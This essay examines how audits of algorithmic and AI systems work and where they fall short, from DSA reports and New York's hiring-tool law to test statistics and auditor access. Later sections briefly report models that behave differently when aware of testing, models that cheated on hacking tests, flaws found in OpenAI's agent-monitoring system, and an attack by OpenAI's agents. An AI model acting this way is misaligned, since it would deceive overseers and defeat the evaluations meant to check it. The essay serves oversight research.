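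For recommender systems, auditors gave no negative conclusions in the second round, compared with 13 to 25 per cent in the first, depending on the rule. Yet KPMG also found that many platforms still explain too little about how they weight the parameters, although the law requires reasons for the parameters' relative importance. It found that some auditors describe their testing method for each obligation, while others do so only for some.

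Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors tested the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. One was the duty to let users choose between recommender options. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find the settings. KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, but reported that it could not get enough evidence.

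The auditors reached positive conclusions on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and a negative one on TikTok. KPMG had asked a harder question about TikTok, so the results do not show that its settings worked less well than Instagram's. Solarova and colleagues found more widely that auditors who admitted gaps in their evidence gave negative conclusions, while audits with unsupported claims reached positive ones. For example, EY wrote that it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure. For Facebook, EY accepted whatever age a user had entered.

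The study covers only four reports and three sets of rules, and it could not include the confidential annexes, which may contain better evidence. It also argues for adding another method to such audits, in which auditors or researchers simulate users and record what the platform shows them. Even so, the differences it describes are visible in the auditors' own words. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) similarly concludes that the effectiveness of the first audits depended on which firm did them and how it defined the key terms. An authority that compared two systems by their audit opinions alone could easily reward the one with the less demanding auditor.

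### What the public sees of a certificate

Despite their faults, DSA reports let outsiders find these problems, which certificates for AI systems mostly don't. Football fans could read a notified body's certificate for the stadium face recognition system in the EU database, but not the body's assessment report, because the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. The stroke detector has no entry in the database, and a loan-scoring system, which goes through internal control, has only the provider's declaration.

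A member of the public can ask a certification body whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid and what it covers, but has no right to the audit report or the list of nonconformities. A customer may be able to get more by requiring it in the contract.

Both certificates give the public a conclusion without the procedures behind it. The public can't find out how a notified body tested software that identifies people in a crowd, although it can find out how BDO checked two tabs on X's home page. New York City's rules for hiring tools fall in between, since employers have to publish a summary of the audit results.

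### A one-page report, line by line

Suppose a bank wants to buy a system that scores loan applicants, and the vendor sends a one-page audit report with a positive opinion. The table covers the report's nine sentences in order.

| Sentence in the report | What it states | What it may imply to the bank | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We examined the LoanSight scoring system." | The auditor looked at a product of that name | It is the version on offer | The version number |
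| "Our work covered personal loans." | Other loans were outside the scope | The system is as good for mortgages | Any countries or groups of applicants that the auditor excluded |
| "We applied the vendor's Fair Lending Policy." | The vendor wrote the criteria | The system meets the law | The text of the policy |
| "The examination covered January to March 2026." | The opinion concerns three months | It still holds today | Any changes since March |
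| "Management gave us all the information we requested." | The vendor refused no request | The auditor had full access | What the auditor requested |
| "We interviewed staff, inspected documents and reviewed test results for a sample of applications." | The auditor asked questions and read documents | The auditor tested the system | Who ran the tests, and on how many applications |
| "Management has addressed the two matters that we raised." | The auditor found two problems and the vendor responded | The problems are gone | What they were, and whether the auditor checked the repairs |
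| "In our opinion, the system complied with the policy in all material respects." | The auditor reached a positive conclusion | The scores are accurate and fair | The level of assurance and the materiality threshold |
| "This report is intended for the vendor's management." | The auditor wrote it for the vendor | The bank may rely on it too | Whether the auditor accepts any responsibility towards the bank |

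There is no sentence about limitations, so the bank might suppose that there were none.

Every sentence could be true of a system the bank would not want. The policy might allow women's approval rate to be up to 10 percentage points below that of men with the same income and repayment record. If the gap is 9 points, the system complies. Or the policy might require correct scores, and the auditor might have used the 5 per cent threshold that EY used for Google Play. In that case, 10,000 wrong scores among 200,000 applications would not have changed the opinion.

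The page also doesn't say how many past applications the tests covered, which could be 50,000 or 50. "In our opinion" suggests reasonable assurance, but the auditor doesn't name a standard, so the bank cannot be sure how much work the auditor did to support the opinion.

The work behind the report may still be excellent, because auditors often summarize a long report briefly. The bank should ask for the full version, the Fair Lending Policy and the test results, and ask the auditor whether it may rely on them. If the vendor refuses, the bank should give the page little weight and test the system on its own past loans.

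## Whether the audit criteria cover the harms: hiring tools in New York City

An auditor can apply the criteria correctly and still miss a harm the criteria don't mention. New York City's rules for hiring software are a good test of how much this matters, because the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of such software, and researchers and state officials have since checked the results. The City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) on 10 November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

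The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated employment decision tools. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. An employer in New York therefore needs an audit to use the tool, whereas an owner in Kazakhstan needs one only to have a system listed.

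The duty falls on employers, who deploy the software, not on the firms that make it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result.

### What the audit computes

Suppose the supermarket chain uses the CV tool in New York, and the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women for interview. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

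If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women do, the women's ratio is 0.82. But the comparison that matters to applicants may be the one at the employer's actual cut-off. If the chain interviews only people who score above 80, and 10 per cent of men but 4 per cent of women do, the women's ratio is 0.4.

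US employment lawyers often use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. It is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't prove whether a tool discriminates. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule or set any other pass mark. An employer satisfies the audit requirement by publishing a summary of the auditor's ratios, whatever they are. The chain could publish a ratio of 0.76, or 0.30, and keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

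### What a good ratio leaves out

The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, in which iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of such a system could have found no disparity by sex, race or ethnicity.

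The audit also doesn't check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample. It would be fair in one sense, but useless to the employer and frustrating for the best-qualified applicants.

Even for sex and race, a high ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool lets through 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.92, but women are five times as likely to be rejected.

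New York City lets employers that use the same vendor's model rely on a shared audit if each contributes its own data. Pooling the data can hide more harms. The table shows an invented case with two employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 0.76 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 0.96 |

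Each employer's ratio is below 0.8, but the disparities run in opposite directions, so the shared audit reports 0.96. The same can happen when one employer combines very different jobs in one audit. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law allows audits to exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the report discloses this. The law also leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the required tests as a minimum and discuss problems with the data, the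 choice of groups and the metrics. Both work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the gaps are easy to verify from the rules.

### What employers have published

To find out how many employers comply, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates or take many interns, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

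The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. These figures are probably a little low, because some employers put the documents where few people would look, and others may send notices only to people who apply.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law.

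The published results look good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But the city's rules allow reports to omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups, so applicants from these groups may not be able to learn from a report how the tool treats people like them.

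In interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, people who work in the audit industry said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that the public reports over-represent tools with favourable results.

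To see how strong that effect could be, suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 36 of the other 60 employers publish their audits, but only 2 of these 40 do, about 5 per cent of the published audits will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40 per cent of all the audits.

Employers have a reason not to publish their audit results. The fine is up to $1,500 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a full year would cost at most $547,500. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could give rejected applicants evidence for a more expensive lawsuit. Federal regulators have been less of a threat since an April 2025 executive order made cases based on unequal outcomes a low priority for agencies, but applicants can still sue.

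More reports have appeared since the Cornell study. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every public one. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which still seems very few for a city of more than eight million people.

### Three reasons why so few audits are public

One reason is that the definition of a covered tool is narrow. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. If the supermarket chain gives the CV score 30 per cent of the weight in its decisions and the interview 40 per cent, the tool falls outside the law. A rival that reverses the two weights needs an audit for the same software. The chain can legally publish nothing, and stricter enforcement wouldn't change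 that.

Employers also decide for themselves whether they are covered, based on how much weight their recruiters give to a score, and outsiders can't check whether they are right. Recruiters who officially give the score 30 per cent of the weight might follow it nearly every time. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been correct and others may have read the rules generously, but the survey couldn't show which were which. One employer in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

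Weak enforcement also lets employers ignore the law even when they know it applies. In a December 2025 report, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

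The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could not have caught employers that had published nothing.

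The department has an arrangement with the city's technology office for help evaluating tools, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted that office about possible violations.

It is hard to say how much each reason contributes, but they call for different remedies. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would address both the law's definition and the employer's discretion. It would also make employers pay for audits of scores that hardly affect anyone, but that seems reasonable in exchange for a rule that outsiders can check.

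### What the city has done since

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track when audits are due, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. These demonstrations could help with the problem of discretion because officials would see how recruiters use a score.

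But the department declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, so the department will miss most violations if it waits for complaints.

The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to identify the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Enforcement could lead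 to more audits being published, but it can't add age, disability or job performance to what they measure.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these gaps. It classifies hiring software mainly by its intended purpose, so a supermarket can't take the CV tool out of the high-risk class by giving the score less weight. Its criteria also include accuracy, but Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level, and an assessor can't tell from test results alone whether a system has reached it.

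In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain why with the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They identify four necessary choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter most.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose 100,000 people have a skin check, and 200 of them have melanoma.

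| Software | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cautious detector | 190 | 5,000 | 95.0% |
| Selective detector | 120 | 300 | 99.6% |

The useless program has the highest statistical accuracy because melanoma is so rare. Of the other two, the cautious detector finds 70 more cancers but raises 4,700 more false alarms, or about 67 for each extra cancer. Someone who thinks missing a cancer is more than 67 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer it. An auditor can confirm every number in the table without learning whether 67 is too many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people would reject the comparison altogether, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system.

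Combining several measures into a single score makes it harder for an assessor to see how the provider weighed them. A developer might also balance the test data by sex and by ethnicity separately but still have very few images of Black women, so a high average could hide poor results for them.

How well the detector must perform depends on how a hospital uses it. If it replaces a dermatologist's annual check of high-risk patients, it arguably has to do better than the dermatologist. A lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a family doctor.

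It is unclear what a correct answer would be for hiring software. The software firm could count a score as correct if it matches recruiters' past decisions, but then it would reward the tool for copying their prejudices. It could use job performance instead, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

The Act requires providers to document which measures they used, justify them, and report accuracy for particular groups of people. So an assessor can reject a file that gives no reasons, or ask why the maker of a melanoma detector reported only the share of correct answers. The planned European standard on accuracy will probably help with this procedure. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle which errors are acceptable, since standards bodies usually avoid such questions and experts disagree on the answers.

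### The case for narrow criteria

Defenders of New York's approach can reply that people can at least check a narrow criterion. The law and its rules specify fairly precisely what an audit must contain, so the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations in audits that the city had already reviewed. Wright and colleagues could compare 386 ratios from different employers because the auditors had all used the same formula. Nobody could compare two melanoma detectors this way if each maker had chosen its own measures and thresholds.

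This is a strong argument for specifying measurements, but a narrow audit still isn't evidence about harms that nobody measured. Vendors also have an incentive to do only what buyers can see. Burnat and Davidson (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In the model, a vendor chooses how open to make its system to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of openness, so the vendor provides no more than that. It spends only as much on reducing harm as the risk of penalties justifies.

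In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. In three other cases, the vendor meets the same visible standard, but the chance of harm varies. It is 37 per cent when customers can't easily switch vendors and there are no independent audits, 27 per cent when switching is easier, and zero when independent audits are added. The numbers don't come from data on real vendors, but they show why meeting a visible requirement may be weak evidence of how much harm remains.

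New York could also require a minimum impact ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest, though any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum of 0.8 would stop the supermarket chain from using a tool with a ratio of 0.76. It would also give employers another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the city would have to fix the definition first.

For the AI Act, the better compromise is probably to standardise the measurements before the thresholds. The EU could require every maker of a melanoma detector to report missed cancers and false alarms in the same way, with separate figures for different skin tones. Assessors could check the figures and hospitals could compare them, but each maker would still have to defend the balance it chose between missed cancers and false alarms.

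## How much the tests behind a report can show

Even if all makers of melanoma detectors reported missed cancers the same way, a detector that missed none of the 20 cancers in its test could still easily miss one in ten in use. Passing a test can show that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, but not that the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose the maker of the stadium face recognition system runs 3,000 comparisons, each between photographs of two different people, and the software never declares a match. If the true rate of false matches is *p*, the chance that one comparison is correct is 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

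The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

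The bound for 3,000 comparisons is 0.1 per cent. A stadium that compares 40,000 visitors with a list of 25 banned fans makes a million comparisons in an afternoon. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about 1,000 of them would be false matches, and stewards could stop one innocent visitor in 40. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. The maker would need three million comparisons without an error to bring the bound down to one false match in a million.

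Testing on this scale is feasible for faces and fingerprints. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, compares "millions upon millions" of biometric records when it evaluates companies' software. It also measures how often the software fails to recognise the same person. An auditor needs both this figure and the false match rate, measured at the same setting, because a maker can avoid false matches by making its software so strict that it hardly ever flags anyone.

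The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not how likely it is that this system is safe. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, one in 20 tests of this size would still come out clean. A maker that retrained its software ten times without improving it, and tested each version, would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result to show the auditor. The auditor should therefore ask for all the test runs, including those that did not come out clean.

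If a test finds errors, the tester can estimate the error rate instead of only putting an upper limit on it. Slides by NIST (2015) discuss a "rule of 30" for biometric tests, under which testers continue until they have seen at least 30 errors. For a system expected to miss 1 per cent of true matches, that takes about 3,000 comparisons in which both samples come from the same person. With 30 errors, the true rate is probably within about 30 per cent of the measured one, so a measured rate of 1 per cent suggests a true rate of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 per cent. A report of 30 errors can thus be more informative than a report of none from a small test.

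### Small groups and different conditions

A sample may be smaller than it looks. If the maker photographs 78 people and compares each with all the others, it gets 3,003 comparisons, but these are not independent, because each face appears in 77 of them. If one person in 100 has a face that the software often confuses with others, a group of 78 would include no such person almost half the time. The auditor therefore needs to know the number of people as well as the number of comparisons.

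The bound also gets weaker when the auditor asks about a particular group. The table shows an invented test with 3,000 independent comparisons and no false matches.

| Comparisons between | Number in the test | Upper bound on the rate | False matches per million comparisons at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two people | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Two women | 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Two people over seventy | 60 | 5% | 50,000 |

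The test provides almost no evidence about older visitors, although the report could truthfully say that the software made no errors with them. To bound the error rate at 0.1 per cent for each of ten groups, the maker would need 3,000 comparisons per group, or 30,000 in total. The unreliability of small samples is also the best argument for New York's rule that bias audits may omit very small groups, since a ratio based on a handful of applicants mostly reflects chance, but a larger sample would be a better solution.

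More test data does not help if it is the wrong kind. Three million error-free comparisons of passport photographs would put an upper limit on the error rate for passport photographs, but not for a stadium camera that films people from above, in the rain and wearing caps. Testing on random pairs of people may also understate the error rate, because two people picked at random often differ in age or sex and are easy to tell apart, while the banned fans on the stadium's list may look much like the rest of the crowd.

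No formula corrects for such differences. The maker has to collect data from real stadiums or explain why its test data is similar enough, and the auditor has to judge the explanation. Testers can also study a system with the people who will use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that included field testing as well as laboratory work.

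### What access lets an auditor check

Auditors can only run the tests that their access allows. The best-known argument for giving them more access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI systems usually had only "black-box" access, meaning they could submit inputs and look at the outputs. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

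Their main objection is that an AI system can receive too many different inputs for an auditor to try them all. The auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss the rare input that causes a failure. Queries also show only the combined effect of a system's parts. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the underlying model would have refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the filter. A developer that knows the auditor's questions in advance can also adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the fault.

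Casper and colleagues therefore argue for two further types of access. With "white-box" access, the auditor can retrain the model and examine it directly, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). With "outside-the-box" access, the auditor can study how the developer built and uses the system, using material such as code, data and internal test results. The table applies these ideas to the CV tool.

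| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | A fault that could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the firm planned its bias tests and recorded the results | The engineers ran the tests badly |
| Queries to the tool | How scores change when only the name on a CV changes | Low scores for an unusual career that the auditor didn't think to try |
| Training and test data | Whether older applicants are missing, and whether test CVs were also in the training data | A bias that the model learned from apparently balanced data |
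| The model's internals | Which features of a CV drive the score, and which small changes cause large errors | Recruiters ignore everyone with a score below 50 |
| Staff and logs | Whether recruiters overrule scores, and whether engineers follow the firm's procedures | Anything that nobody logged or wants to talk about |

More access of one of these types does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor with the model's weights but no logs could explain a score in detail without learning that recruiters treat it as final.

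An audit based only on documents tends to have the weakest evidence. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documenting how they collected and processed data as time-consuming and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once. An auditor may therefore find little documentation for a good system, or a thorough file that mostly reflects the skill of a technical writer.

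Logs are closer to what happened, but the company under audit usually controls them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. An AI system's own account of what it did ranks lowest, followed by logs that the provider could edit. Records that reveal any later tampering rank higher, and records created by specially protected hardware rank highest because they are hard to fake in the first place. An ordinary audit of a hiring tool probably doesn't need such hardware, but the auditor should at least state who kept the logs.

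*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every informative audit needs at least query access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system. Queries work on any type of model, and an auditor can repeat them thousands of times. They also carry less risk of leaking trade secrets than deeper access does. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough, which is compatible with the view that they are necessary.

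An auditor who can submit 50,000 applications to the CV tool will probably learn more about average differences in how it treats men and women than one who can only read the firm's file. Deeper access is useful for finding failures that are rare or deliberately hidden. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks, such as letting auditors run analyses on a model without copying it, or having them work in a secure room. EU notified bodies already have a legal right to relevant data and, as a last resort, to the model.

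### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn differences in access into a scale that readers of a report can understand. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. Each level specifies roughly what the auditor sees and which problems the audit would still miss.

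| Level | Typical access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system and a little internal information, for weeks or a few months | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new types of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
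| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, incident information and staff interviews, for months | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety, for years | The company made no large training run that it failed to disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
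| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says, so a company could hide a problem and still receive a report that lists none. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

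Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier of AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible, but thought they might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, at least $1 million for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels.

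Even the cheapest of these audits could cost as much as the software firm behind the CV tool owns. The last column of the table is the part of the proposal that is useful to such a firm. It would cost an auditor of the CV tool almost nothing to list the faults that the audit could have missed, which the label "reasonable assurance" doesn't identify. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a company could get a better report by showing the auditor less.

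The scale is still a proposal, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. Some of the people who proposed it work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit if deeper audits became normal. But the reasoning about what each type of access can reveal doesn't depend on their motives.

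### Why general-purpose models and agents are harder to test

The CV tool takes one type of input and returns a number. A tester can draw a random sample of last year's applications, define a failure in advance and use the rule of three. A general-purpose language model accepts any text. One user might ask for a polite rejection letter in Polish and the next for legal advice, and the tester has no complete list of future requests to sample from. If the model answers 3,000 test questions without a serious error, the bound of 0.1 per cent applies only to questions like those.

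Testers therefore often look for failures deliberately, for example by posing as a user who tries to get dangerous instructions. This is a good way to find faults, but if the tester finds none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the requests were not a random sample of normal use. The result depends on the tester's skill and imagination. VentureBeat reported that after OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

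Agents add further problems because their failures can be actions with lasting effects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as AI systems that plan their own work, use external tools and carry out many steps with little human involvement. A recruitment agent might rank applicants, interview some of them by chat, book meetings in a manager's calendar and send rejection emails. An employer can correct a wrong score before acting on it, but if the agent wrongly sends rejection emails to 300 applicants, they may have taken other jobs by the time the employer finds the mistake.

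To test such an agent, the auditor needs a working calendar, mailbox and applicant database, or realistic copies of them. The agent's action at step 40 may depend on what it found in the calendar at step 12, so two runs of the same task can differ. A copy also leaves things out. If no manager in the test ever cancels a meeting, the auditor won't see how the agent reacts to a cancellation.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test steps without a mistake, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 0.1 per cent per step. At that rate, it would make at least one mistake in about 10 per cent of 100-step tasks. At 1 per cent per step, it would do so in 63 per cent of them. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them, so it overstates the risk for agents that check their own work.

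Testing whole tasks avoids these assumptions, but it takes much longer. If each task lasts an hour, 3,000 tasks require 125 days of running time, although testers can run many at once. If testers run only 100 tasks and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

A good result can also mislead even when the sample is large. Some models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Others get good scores by breaking the rules of the test. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models for hacking ability and found that all of them tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). An auditor who looked only at the final scores could mistake cheating for skill, so someone has to check how the model reached its answers.

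Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the actions an agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An auditor could use the same inventory to see what the tests left out. If the recruitment agent can delete applicant records and no test included a situation where it might do so, the auditor should note this in the report.

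### Auditors inside AI companies

Outside testers find faults that companies have missed. In October 2026 the research group METR said a pilot exercise had uncovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards it has in use, but METR has not checked the repairs. An auditor who had only read OpenAI's description of the system would probably not have found the vulnerabilities.

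The pilot concerned a company's safeguards rather than one product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already taken this broader view, assessing risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model is not enough, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release and much of the risk depends on the controls around it. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It does such work itself, so it is hardly neutral, but an auditor who sees only the final version can't check what happened earlier.

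OpenAI began a trial of this approach in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs, some of OpenAI's internal tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

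This access goes far beyond submitting queries, but Transluce itself writes that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about unreleased models. In return, Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any audit report could list refused requests in the same way.

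Critics consider the programme too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that staff help auditors notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

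By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing the scope of Apollo's pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training, and that OpenAI calls this claim a mischaracterisation. Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If it cannot reach one, Apollo should issue the equivalent of a disclaimer of opinion instead of reporting that it found no problem.

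Auditors with full access can have more material than they can read. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read in full. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyse them (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). It still had doubts about how reliable the AI readers were.

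Adding AI readers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 20 per cent of suspicious episodes. Two readers would both miss 4 per cent if their misses were independent, but 12 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's general formula, *n* readers whose misses have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred readers are equivalent to slightly less than two. An auditor would do better to add a model from a different family, or to have a person recheck the most important findings, than to run more copies of the same model.

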